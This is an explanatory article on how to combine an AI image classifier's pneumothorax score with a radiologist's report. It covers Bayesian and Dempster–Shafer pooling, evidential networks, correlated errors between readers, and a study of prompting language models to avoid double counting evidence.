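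The methods also differ, less obviously, when two mild signals agree. If both scores are 0.15, each is below the threshold, and either kind of average is also 0.15. Bayes' rule gives 0.22, because each signal raised the probability above the prior. A system that pools scores only when they disagree would miss such patients.

All four rules need two probabilities of the same event. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, decided against multiplying because their specialist models describe heart tracings and heart ultrasounds in words, which are not calibrated probabilities over a shared list of diagnoses. Their system instead weights each description in proportion to its confidence × (1 − its conflict with the others), and a general language model reads the descriptions and weights together.

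With only two sources, the conflict score in this formula is the same for both and cancels out, so the more confident source gets more weight however much they disagree. Other systems can have the same problem, because a disagreement between two sources shows that at least one is wrong, but identifying which requires other information. Wang and colleagues still use the average conflict as one of three parts of an uncertainty score that can trigger referral to a clinician.

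### Learning the rule from past cases

A designer with enough past cases can fit the rule instead of choosing it. The usual tool is logistic regression, here applied to the two log-odds:

pooled log-odds = c + w₁ × image log-odds + w₂ × report log-odds

Fitting picks the two weights and the constant c that best predict the known diagnoses. Bayes' rule is the special case where both weights are 1 and c is minus the prior log-odds, which makes c about 2.2 on the ward. With c at zero, weights of 1 give the rule that only multiplies the odds, and weights of ½ average the log-odds. Fitted weights can lie between or outside these values, and they can also correct for a score that is too extreme.

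Trick and Rothkopf derive almost the same formula in a different way, by modeling how each classifier's outputs are distributed for each true diagnosis. In one symmetrical case, the best combination raises each classifier's probabilities to a power and multiplies the results. For a yes-or-no finding, those powers are the weights w₁ and w₂. A classifier whose outputs are more consistent and more certain gets a higher power, so it influences the result more.

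In this regression, a given image score shifts the result by the same amount whatever the report contains. Adding an interaction term, w₃ × image log-odds × report log-odds, removes that restriction. The weight on the image score then becomes w₁ + w₃ × report log-odds. If w₁ were 1 and w₃ were 0.1, the image score would have a weight of about 0.65 when the report score is 0.03 and about 1.15 when it is 0.81. This could happen if radiologists often recognise the skin folds that the classifier wrongly flags, because a high image score is then weaker evidence when a radiologist has looked and found nothing.

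The interaction term depends heavily on the disagreements, which are few. Excluding misread reports, the heart CT study by Brin and colleagues produced only 15 disagreements. The patient had an embolus in ten of them (67%), with a standard 95% confidence interval of 38% to 88%. On the invented ward, about 18 patients in every 1,000 have an image score near 0.80 and a negative report. A designer would need about 100 such patients to estimate the share with a pneumothorax to within ten percentage points. Finding them would take records of more than 5,000 patients after a chest procedure, each with a diagnosis from CT or follow-up.

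A regression without an interaction term learns its weights mostly from patients whose classifier result and report agree, and those weights may not suit patients whose results conflict. Overall accuracy will look good even if they don't, because the agreements dominate it. The designer should therefore check calibration separately among the disagreements, even if the sample supports only a rough answer. With little data, a reasonable compromise is to start from the weights given by Bayes' rule and let the fit move away from them only when the data clearly favour it.

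### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's two doctors

The rules so far represent each signal by a single probability. Dempster–Shafer theory, which grew out of work by Arthur Dempster in 1967 and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer, also lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. A doctor who is 70% sure that a patient has either meningitis or concussion, but has no view on which, can assign 0.70 to the pair without dividing it between them. These amounts are called masses, and a source's masses add up to 1. The belief in a diagnosis is the mass assigned to it alone, and its plausibility is the total mass assigned to any set of diagnoses that includes it.

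Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from one by every mass from the other. Each product is assigned to the diagnoses that the two sets share. If one source's mass is on "meningitis or concussion" and the other's is on "concussion or tumour", the product goes to concussion. Products from sets that share no diagnosis are added together to give the conflict mass, K. The rule discards K and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again.

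*A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, Shafer's book, drew a famous objection from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, traces a long debate about conflicting evidence to his 1984 review of the book. In Zadeh's example, two doctors examine the same patient. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The products are:

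- meningitis and concussion: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which is conflict
- meningitis and tumour: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is conflict
- tumour and concussion: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which is conflict
- tumour and tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

K is 0.9999, which leaves only the mass of 0.0001 on the tumour. Dividing this by 1 − K, also 0.0001, gives 1, so the rule makes a tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

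One reply is that the arithmetic is right and the problem is in the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both are completely reliable, the patient cannot have meningitis or concussion, so only a tumour is possible. Bayes' rule with equal priors gives the same answer from the same numbers. The result depends entirely on the zeros. If each doctor had moved 0.01 from their favoured diagnosis to the other's, the combined probability would be 0.005 for a tumour and almost 0.50 for each of the other two.

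Another reply is to include the doctors' reliability. If each is 90% reliable, a tenth of each doctor's mass becomes uncommitted, and Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, with 0.05 still uncommitted. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which cites a 2005 response to Zadeh by Rolf Haenni, gives similar figures of 0.495 for each of the two main diagnoses and about 0.01 for the tumour. The same figures follow from assuming only that at least one of the doctors is right.

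These replies are logically convincing, but they rely on whoever supplies the numbers to mean them literally. Software can easily produce a probability that rounds to zero, with nobody there to check whether the outcome is really impossible. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* sides with the critics, arguing that one source can dictate the result and that the rule cannot manage conflict. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) still describes counterintuitive results under high conflict as the reason for a large body of research.

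Much of that research changes what happens to K, the conflicting mass. Yager's rule moves it to the uncommitted mass, so in Zadeh's example the tumour gets 0.0001 and the other 0.9999 is uncommitted. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a method for combining passages retrieved by a search system, lets the designer choose how much of the conflict to move and keeps K as a separate diagnostic number. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) gives a new justification for the version of Dempster's rule that omits the final division and so keeps the conflict visible in the result.

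*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) prefers Dempster's original rule, on the grounds that the division "strictly penalizes conflicting evidence". Zadeh's example suggests the opposite, because the division scales whatever belief survives the conflict back up to a total of one, however little survives.

For the invented patient, we can treat each score as a pair of masses, one for pneumothorax and one against. The product for pneumothorax is 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.024, the product against is 0.20 × 0.97 = 0.194, and the remaining 0.782 is the conflict, K. Dempster's rule divides 0.024 by 1 − K, which gives 0.11 for pneumothorax. Multiplying the odds without dividing by the prior gives the same answer, because the two rules are identical when there is no uncommitted mass. Dempster's rule therefore also counts the ward's low prior twice, unless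 the designer first removes it from one of the scores. Yager's rule would leave 0.024 for pneumothorax, 0.194 against and 0.782 undecided, which doesn't help in choosing an action but makes the conflict obvious.

K is an imperfect measure of disagreement, though. When two sources both give a pneumothorax a probability of 0.50, they agree completely, yet K is 0.50.

### Evidential neural networks

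Engineers revived these ideas for neural networks, where the uncommitted mass offers a way to express that a network has little to go on. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, built the system that most later work in this line extends. A "view" is one kind of input, such as an image or a text. Each view has its own network, which outputs an amount of evidence for each possible class, zero or more, instead of probabilities. With K now standing for the number of classes, and S for the total evidence plus K:

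belief in a class = evidence for that class / S

uncertainty = K / S

Han and colleagues give three examples with three classes. Evidence of 40, 1 and 1 gives an uncertainty of 0.07, almost no evidence for any class gives an uncertainty near 1, and evidence of 5, 5 and 5 gives 0.17. In the last two cases each class has a probability of one third, so an ordinary classifier's output would look the same for both, but the uncertainty shows whether evidence is lacking or balanced.

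The system then combines the views with Dempster's rule. The rule gives very uncertain views little influence, which is sensible when a sensor fails or a report is blank. But adding a view can never raise the uncertainty, even if it contradicts the first. Suppose that two evidential networks gave the invented patient's two scores, 0.80 and 0.03, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. The combined probability would be 0.14, and the combined uncertainty would be about 0.002, less than a tenth of the uncertainty of either score alone, despite the conflict between them.

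Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, set out to fix this. Their method averages the evidence from the views, which makes the combined uncertainty:

2 × u₁ × u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

The method is presented as one that raises uncertainty when views conflict. However, its formula uses only the two uncertainties, not the classes the views support. A second view raises the uncertainty if it is less certain than the first, whether or not the two agree. For the invented patient, the method gives a probability of 0.42, which is the average of the two scores, and an uncertainty of 0.02, the same as each signal had before. That is better than 0.002, but it still doesn't reflect the conflict.

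Xu and colleagues calculate a separate degree of conflict by multiplying the distance between the two probabilities by the certainty of each view. It is 0.74 for the invented patient and zero for two sources that both give 0.50, so it measures disagreement better than Dempster's K. They use it mainly in training, where a penalty on conflict pushes the views' networks towards agreement. Copying that step in a medical system is risky, because an image network trained to agree with reports may also learn to repeat radiologists' misses, where disagreement would have been useful.

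The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, faces, birds and similar collections, and created the conflicts themselves by adding noise or swapping in a view from a different class. The bird collection is the closest to a radiograph and a report because it pairs photographs with text descriptions. On that collection, the method's accuracy fell from 98.5% on normal pairs to 76.5% on the test set with conflicts, where the next best method reached 74.4%. Natural conflicts in a hospital may look quite different from these artificial ones.

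*A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later criticised averaging in the opposite situation, when the views agree. In its example, two views support the same sleep stage with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging the evidence gives 0.436, so adding the second view raises the uncertainty from 0.3 even though it supports the first. The paper's own rule measures the conflict between the views and uses it to decide how to mix two formulas. With full agreement it multiplies the uncertainties, giving 0.24, and with complete conflict it gives 0.436 again. This rule does use the content of the two opinions, but if they are equally confident, even complete conflict leaves the uncertainty unchanged. For the invented patient, the uncertainty would fall slightly, from 0.02 to 0.016. None of the three methods would therefore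 give a high uncertainty for two strong, opposed signals, so a designer who wants to detect such cases has to keep a separate measure of conflict.

The uncertainties that go into these formulas may also be unreliable. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the part of the uncertainty that should reflect a lack of training data does not disappear even with infinite data. They conclude that when evidential methods work well in practice, they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, describe the measure as relative rather than absolute. An uncertainty of 0.02 may rank one case against another from the same network, but it doesn't correspond to a known number of past patients.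 It is also risky to compare it with another network's 0.02, as happens when combining an image network with a text network.

There is little medical evidence for these methods. *Multimodal Medical Image Classification via Synergistic Learning Pre-training* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added the method of Han and colleagues to a classifier for images of the digestive tract. Accuracy rose from 76.17% to 77.04% on one collection and from 78.00% to 78.67% on another, or about five more correct images in the first test set and eight in the second. The second view was a synthetic image generated from the first, so it could add little independent evidence when the two views conflicted.

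### Keeping the conflict visible

*EnTrust* (Mahapatra, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reports conflict to the user. It combines different kinds of scan of the same patient to outline a structure such as a tumour, a task called segmentation. It does not use text.

A separate encoder processes each scan, and the system sorts the results into three parts: what the scans share, what only one of them shows, and a map of where they contradict each other. During training, a penalty on statistical overlap keeps the three parts distinct. All three then guide a generative model, which draws five candidate outlines from different random starting points. The candidates should differ where the scans conflict, and the system uses their spread to calculate an uncertainty value for each point in the image. It also disturbs the starting points in areas of conflict, in case the model assigns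 high confidence to a wrong outline there. A final component adjusts the confidence to match how often the outline is correct.

On a collection of brain tumour scans, the outlines overlapped the reference with a Dice score of 0.892 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.865 for the strongest competitor. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.061, compared with 0.101. It was also 36% to 39% smaller than that competitor's on the three other collections, although two of these had only 15 and 34 test cases. The conflict map accounts for only part of this improvement. Removing the final adjustment left the accuracy of the outlines unchanged but increased the calibration error by 58%. Removing only the conflict map made both accuracy and calibration worse.

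The practical argument for the map is that clinicians can act on a conflict more easily than on a low confidence score. A radiologist who can see that two types of MRI scan disagree at the edge of a tumour can order another type. Mahapatra and colleagues acknowledge that reader studies are still needed to show whether the maps help clinicians or only mark edges that everyone expects to be uncertain.

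A report has no pixels, so a system for images and reports can't use the method directly. It could do something similar by showing the area of the radiograph that raised the image score next to the sentence that lowered the report score.

### What one pooled number hides

Two more invented patients on the ward show why the separate scores are worth keeping. The first has image and report scores of 0.25 each, perhaps because the classifier found a faint line and the radiologist wrote a hedged sentence about it. The second has an image score of 0.80 and a report score of 0.027, almost the same as in the running case. Bayes' rule gives both patients a pooled probability of 0.50.

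The first patient's two readings agree but are both tentative, so rereading the radiograph may not settle much, and another image would probably help more. The second patient has two strong readings that contradict each other. Either the classifier has raised a false alarm or the radiologist has missed a pneumothorax, and someone who looks at the right part of the image may be able to tell which.

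The second patient's 0.50 also depends much more on how the evidence is weighted. If the image evidence deserved only half the weight that Bayes' rule gives it, the first patient's probability would fall to 0.37 and the second's to 0.14, which is below the ward's threshold. If the report evidence deserved half weight instead, the first patient's probability would again be 0.37, but the second's would rise to 0.67. An error in the weights can thus reverse the decision for the second patient without changing it for the first. A system should therefore store the image and report scores alongside the pooled probability.

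## What goes wrong when the signals are treated as independent

The invented patient's pooled probability of 0.53 came from applying Bayes' rule as if the classifier's errors and the radiologist's errors were unrelated. They usually overlap to some degree, because both readings start from the same radiograph and the classifier may have learned from radiologists' reports. The radiologist may also have seen the classifier's output or edited an AI-written draft. In the example below, this overlap barely changes the risk for patients whose two signals conflict, but it greatly increases the number of errors among patients whose signals agree.

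### Where shared errors come from

Some findings are hard for anyone to see. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, compared a commercial classifier with CT on radiographs of emergency and intensive care patients who were lying down. The classifier detected 97.4% of large pneumothoraces (those with an air pocket deeper than 35 mm on CT), but only 44.9% of smaller ones. Specialists reading without the classifier detected 94.4% of the large ones and 65.6% overall, so most of the pneumothoraces they missed were also small.

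If both the classifier and radiologists miss small pneumothoraces more often than large ones, their errors will overlap more than independence predicts, even if nothing else connects them. Suppose that half of 1,000 pneumothoraces are large and half are small. The classifier misses 1% of the large ones and 19% of the small ones, while radiologists miss 5% of the large ones and 45% of the small ones. Overall, the classifier misses 100 and radiologists miss 250, so independent errors would leave 25 that both miss. But if the errors are independent only among pneumothoraces of the same size, the number that both miss is about 43, nearly all of them small.

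Software engineers found the same problem decades ago. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment with 27 independently written versions of one program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. A theory published in 1985 had already suggested that this would happen because some inputs are harder than others, no matter who writes the program.

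A classifier and a radiologist can also raise the same false alarm. Skin folds caused 10 of the 19 false alarms that Nakamura and colleagues recorded for their classifier, and a radiologist can mistake a fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. In the stroke study by Endler and colleagues, surviving brain tissue misled both the classifier and the radiologists.

Training can pass radiologists' habits on to the classifier. Labeling hundreds of thousands of radiographs by hand is expensive, so developers often use software to extract the labels from existing reports. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared labels based on reports with labels based on images. For 500 chest radiographs, five radiologists labeled each image and another radiologist labeled the closing section of each report. Pneumothorax was too rare in the test set to include. Across eight other labels, average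 agreement measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain wording was counted.

Some of these mismatches came from the labeling instructions, some from the older images and clinical history available to the radiologist who wrote the report, and some from what radiologists choose to mention. In 101 of the 500 cases, the image label was positive for an enlarged heart and the report label was negative. Jain and colleagues explain that intensive care radiologists often leave out an enlarged heart unless it has changed. A classifier trained on thousands of such reports learns to give low scores to images with findings that radiologists tend to leave out. Random label errors do less harm because they don't train the classifier to miss any particular kind of case.

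Jain and colleagues' method could create a new overlap between the image and report scores. They trained a text model to predict a vision model's output for an image from the wording of the report. Its labels matched the image labels better than a standard text model's did, which makes it useful for building training sets. But it would be a poor source of report scores, because it could repeat the vision model's mistakes.

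A radiologist who can see the classifier's output is also no longer an independent reader. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 radiographs to 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye, first without and then with a classifier's marks. For subtle pneumothoraces, the doctors first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the alert, they said they would order a CT in 211 of those cases (62.2%). Every alert in this simulation was correct, so the influence was helpful, but Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which incorrect advice from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

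If a radiologist reports a pneumothorax after seeing the classifier's flag, her agreement adds less evidence than it would have if she had read the image blind. If she still writes "no pneumothorax", she has probably considered the marked area and rejected it, which may make her report stronger evidence than a blind reading. A system can only account for this if it records whether the classifier's output was on screen before she signed the report.

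### When AI drafts the report

The link is even closer when a tool drafts the report, because a program has then read the image for both signals. Programs with different designs can still make similar errors. Trick and Rothkopf trained two quite different kinds of classifier on the same genetic data, and the correlations between the classifiers' outputs ranged from 0.50 to 0.69. When they trained one kind of classifier on two different data sets, the range was 0.46 to 0.71. A hospital that buys its classifier and its drafting tool from different companies may therefore still have two signals with much the same weaknesses.

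The radiologist's edits restore some independence, but it is hard to know how much. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-generated reports and made 369 corrections. In 295 cases (80%), only one of the three made the correction. The proportion was about 85% for reports written by people, so reviewers' differing standards explain part of the disagreement. Still, whether an error in a draft survives may depend heavily on who signs the report.

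Aidoc's First Read, the investigational drafting tool mentioned earlier, interprets the image directly and writes a full draft report. The company released preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT and chest radiograph cases at the end of November 2026, Imaging Technology News reported. According to Aidoc, reviewers found important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports that radiologists wrote with the tool and 4.4% of those written without it. Even if independent studies confirm this improvement, they would not necessarily show that the remaining errors fall in different cases from a classifier's. Amoei and colleagues point out that a model can become more accurate on average but worse as a check if its remaining errors shift to cases that the other reader also gets wrong.

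Sensitivity, specificity and overlap with the classifier should be measured separately for signed reports that began as AI drafts and for reports that radiologists wrote from scratch. An unsigned AI draft should be treated as the output of a second image classifier. If the two programs agree about a patient, that is weaker evidence than a radiologist agreeing with the classifier.

### What correlated signals are worth

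Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. When the sources are equally good, their errors follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation *r*, *k* sources are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Two sources with a correlation of *r* are equivalent to 2/(1 + *r*) independent sources. That is two sources when *r* is 0, 1.25 when *r* is 0.6, and one when *r* is 1.

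Suppose the prior is 0.50 and two signals each give a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. If they are independent, the odds multiply to 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. With a correlation of 0.6, the pair provides as much evidence as 1.25 independent signals, so the odds are 9 to the power 1.25, or about 15.6 to 1, a probability of 0.94. With a correlation of 1, the second signal repeats the first and the probability stays at 0.90. In that case, a system that assumed independence would calculate an error rate of one in 82 for such patients, when the true rate is one in ten.

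Adding more correlated sources soon stops helping. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of sources with a correlation of 0.6 can be worth more than 1.67 independent ones. This limit matters when a designer runs the same text model several times on one report to confirm a label. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between a language model's errors when it repeatedly extracted information from the same document. By the formula, even unlimited rereadings would be worth only about 1.4 independent ones. They could also correct only misreadings of the text, not the radiologist's own errors, such as missing the pneumothorax.

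Bara's experiments also show that false confidence builds up quickly. A language model wrote between one and 32 reports from a single source of evidence, and a pooling rule treated them as independent. The rule's stated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range narrowed as if each report were new evidence.

The formula is a rough guide for an image and a report because they are rarely equally informative. It is also inexact for yes-or-no signals. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the exact value of three agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source, each correct 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three were worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. For decisions about patients, counting how often both signals are wrong on the same case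 is better than relying on the formula.

### Ten thousand patients

The next example uses 10,000 invented patients from the ward, of whom 1,000 have a pneumothorax. In both versions of the table, the classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and the reports have a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.98. In the version with shared errors, radiologists miss 60% of the pneumothoraces that the classifier misses, and the classifier and the report both raise a false alarm in 0.8% of patients without a pneumothorax. If the errors were independent, those figures would be 25% and 0.2%.

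| Result | Independent: with / without pneumothorax | Risk | Shared errors: with / without pneumothorax | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 675 / 18 | 97.4% | 710 / 72 | 90.8% |
| Only the classifier positive | 225 / 882 | 20.3% | 190 / 828 | 18.7% |
| Only the report positive | 75 / 162 | 31.6% | 40 / 108 | 27.0% |
| Both negative | 25 / 7,938 | 0.3% | 60 / 7,992 | 0.7% |

The number of pneumothoraces that both signals miss rises from 25 to 60. Among patients with two positive results, the share of false alarms rises from 2.6% to 9.2%. The risk when only the classifier is positive hardly moves, from 20.3% to 18.7%. (Those figures happen to lie on either side of the ward's 0.20 threshold, so an automatic rule would still change its decision for this whole group.)

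The patient in our running example is in the group with a positive classifier and a negative report, but her image score of 0.80 puts her at higher risk than the group's average. With shared errors, radiologists miss 190 of the 900 pneumothoraces that the classifier flags, or 21% instead of 25%, and correctly report 92% of its false alarms as negative instead of 98%. If those proportions hold for patients with her score, her probability falls only from the earlier 0.51 to about 0.48, and the ward would send a doctor either way.

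Referring disagreements to a clinician would not prevent most of the harm in this example. Even if clinicians resolved every disagreement correctly, 132 errors (60 missed pneumothoraces and 72 false alarms) would remain among the patients whose signals agree. A designer who assumed independence would expect 43 such errors. There would also be fewer disagreements than expected, 1,166 instead of 1,344, so someone watching only the referral list might think the system was working well.

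It doesn't take a very strong correlation to produce these results. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the general formula for the share of patients with a finding whom two tests both miss:

(1 − sensitivity₁) × (1 − sensitivity₂) + covariance

The covariance is zero when the errors are independent. Here it is 0.060 − 0.025, or 0.035, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.27 between the two signals' misses. The covariance would reach its maximum of 0.075 if radiologists missed everything the classifier missed. *A Bayesian framework* used the midpoint of the possible range to represent moderate dependence in its simulations, and the covariance here is slightly below that. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the correlation is only 0.14.

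Published studies suggest that the overlap in missed findings varies widely. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI acted as the first reader of mammograms and a radiologist as the second. The AI had also missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the second reader missed, or 71%. The radiologists could see what the AI had marked, so some of this overlap may come from reliance on the AI rather than from difficult images. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, a study of nodules on chest radiographs, the AI missed one of the eight nodules that radiologists had missed, or 12.5%. The invented example falls between the two, with the classifier missing 60 of the 250 pneumothoraces that the reports miss, or 24%.

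The number of cases that both signals miss also depends on the sensitivity of each. For the ten pneumothoraces in the study by Niehoff and colleagues, a commercial classifier and the written reports each had a sensitivity of 0.70. If both signals had that sensitivity in general, both would miss 90 of every 1,000 pneumothoraces if their errors were independent, and 300 if their errors overlapped completely.

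### Measuring the overlap

Two readers can miss similar kinds of finding in different patients. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, masses made up 40.5% of the cancers that AI missed and 41.6% of those that human readers missed, but these percentages don't show whether they missed cancers in the same patients. To find that out, a hospital has to compare both signals with a reliable diagnosis, case by case.

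Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a model, a hospital should measure how often the model and a clinician get the same cases wrong. Clinicians record their answers without seeing the model's, the model works from the same information, and reviewers count the cases that both got right, that only one got wrong and that both got wrong. The proposal concerns language models, but the same count works for a classifier and a report. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

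Checking whether errors are independent requires a large sample. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. If there are too few data to tell, the hospital should check more cases or restrict the tool's use. With the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

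A hospital also needs separate counts for patients with and without the finding, because shared misses and shared false alarms have different consequences. On the invented ward, 1,000 patients would include only about ten pneumothoraces that the classifier missed. If radiologists had also missed six of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share of classifier misses that radiologists also miss would run from 31% to 83%. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way would require about 100 classifier misses, or about 10,000 patients with a verified diagnosis.

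Those patients must include some with two negative results, who rarely have a CT. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* shows how shared misses stay hidden. Two radiologists and three AI tools assessed 3,902 head CT examinations for bleeding, and all five agreed that 3,517 were negative. Reviewers checked only the other 385, so the study could not find any bleed that all five had missed. It did find eight that both radiologists had missed and at least one AI tool had detected. According to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, estimates are usually biased when one test's result decides who gets the next test and the analysis ignores this.

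With enough verified cases, the simplest remedy is to use one likelihood ratio for each combination of results instead of multiplying separate ratios. In the table, two positive results occur in 71% of patients with a pneumothorax and, when the errors are shared, in 0.8% of patients without one. Their joint likelihood ratio is therefore 0.71/0.008, or about 89, whereas multiplying the separate ratios would give about 338. Using joint ratios doesn't require knowing why the errors overlap, but dividing the scores into many levels would leave too few patients in each combination to estimate its ratio.

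### Pooling rules that allow for correlation

A regression fitted to both scores together, as described earlier, accounts for their average overlap. If two equally good signals have a correlation of 0.6 and the other assumptions behind the formula hold, the fitted weight on each will be about 0.63 instead of 1. Fitting a separate regression for each signal and then multiplying the results would not account for the overlap.

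Trick and Rothkopf's model represents the overlap explicitly by treating each classifier's output as a mixture of a component that both classifiers share and a component specific to that classifier. Fitting the model to labeled cases shows how each classifier's outputs vary for each true diagnosis and how large the shared component is. For a new patient, the model estimates which diagnosis best explains the two outputs together. When the shared component is zero, the model becomes an ordinary independent pooling rule.

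In simulations, the benefit of combining two classifiers shrank steadily as their correlation rose and disappeared at a correlation of 1. Rules that assumed independence produced more confident predictions as the correlation rose, when the predictions should have become less confident. At high correlations, these rules performed worse than either classifier alone. Trick and Rothkopf also tested their model on the genetic data and on two bookmakers' odds for football matches, which had a correlation close to 1. Combining the bookmakers' odds was no better than modeling one bookmaker's odds, but combining the genetic classifiers, which were less correlated, improved performance.

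None of the tests was medical. The model handles only positive correlation, and it has no simple formula, so each result requires repeated random sampling. Trick and Rothkopf gave every outcome the same prior, so a ward would have to set its own priors. Most importantly, the model needs labeled cases, and if the labels come from the reports, it will estimate that the reports are always right.

Designers who can't measure how much the signals overlap can choose a conservative rule. Shao and colleagues mention two, covariance intersection for numerical estimates and the cautious rule for belief functions like those in Dempster–Shafer theory. Under both rules, combining a signal with an exact copy of itself changes nothing. The same is true of averaging the log-odds of two probabilities, so two scores of 0.90 give 0.90. If the signals were independent and the prior were 0.50, the correct result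 would be 0.988, and averaging would have discarded useful evidence.

"Conservative" here means cautious about claiming certainty, which is not always safer for the patient. Averaging the earlier pair of 0.15 scores leaves the patient on routine observation, which is the wrong decision if the errors are independent. A sensible check is to calculate the pooled probability twice, once assuming independence and once assuming the strongest plausible overlap. If both results lead to the same action, the exact correlation doesn't matter for that patient.

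A hospital can get some information about overlap without any statistics by recording which reports began as drafts, which classifier version ran, and whether the radiologist saw its output. Software can't reliably work this out later from the text. When Bara tested a method that grouped reports by similarity, changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources altered it by only 0.04.

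### Telling a language model to count each source once

If a language model combines the evidence, a designer might try to prevent double counting by telling the model in the prompt to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction in late 2026. They created 2,976 artificial problems in which two sources each sent three reports about a yes-or-no question. Each report was correct 65% of the time, and the correlation between reports from one source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt stated these figures, so every problem had an exact answer.

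When the correlation was 0, the three reports from a source erred independently despite sharing a label. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction to count only one report per source. With it, they followed the rule perfectly, which made their answers worse. The average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.21. For example, with one source and a prior of 0.50, three independent reports that agree give a probability of 0.86, but counting only one gives 0.65.

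The instruction did not make these two models worse when the correlation was 1, because the extra reports then contained nothing new. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that tended to overcount, got worse with the instruction at correlations of 0 and 0.3 and better at 0.6 and 1. GPT-6 Luna improved by 0.014 at a correlation of 0, although it rarely followed the rule. Without the instruction, it had mostly stayed close to the prior, and the instruction moved it in the right direction. These comparisons between models were descriptive and were not part of the study's two main preregistered tests.

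A less strict note worked better for the strong models. It said that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may still add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note caused almost no loss in any of the four models, although Haiku gained less from it than from the stricter instruction when the correlation was high.

A hospital usually can't state the correlation in the prompt because nobody has measured it. In an exploratory test on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description and withheld the underlying figures. The number of problems in which Opus matched the full-information answer fell from 998 to 319, and for Sol it fell from 998 to 435. The models' accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence of how they would weigh a radiograph against a report when the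 errors the two share are unknown. Shao and colleagues recommend running the same labeled cases with and without the instruction, and adopting it only if it moves the probabilities closer to the true outcomes.

Prompting does not reliably make a model's errors differ from a person's, either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in prediction tasks outside medicine. In all but one of the cases tested, the errors stayed positively correlated even when the models were prompted to correct for human mistakes, argue the opposite case or rely on different information.

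## Letting a vision-language model settle the conflict

A designer could instead give the radiograph and the report to one vision-language model, ask whether the patient has a pneumothorax, and act on the answer. Nobody would have to estimate a prior or a correlation for the pooling formula, and no case would be referred to a clinician for another look. But the model would have to weigh the image against the text sensibly when they conflict. Researchers have tested this by deliberately creating conflicts.

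### Swapping the text or the image

In May 2026, Restrepo and colleagues reported testing eight vision-language models on 1,000 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a large research collection. Half of the radiographs were labeled "no finding". Each of the others had exactly one of five abnormalities, which included an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs but not pneumothorax. The models received a radiograph with accompanying text and answered yes or no to whether the image was abnormal.

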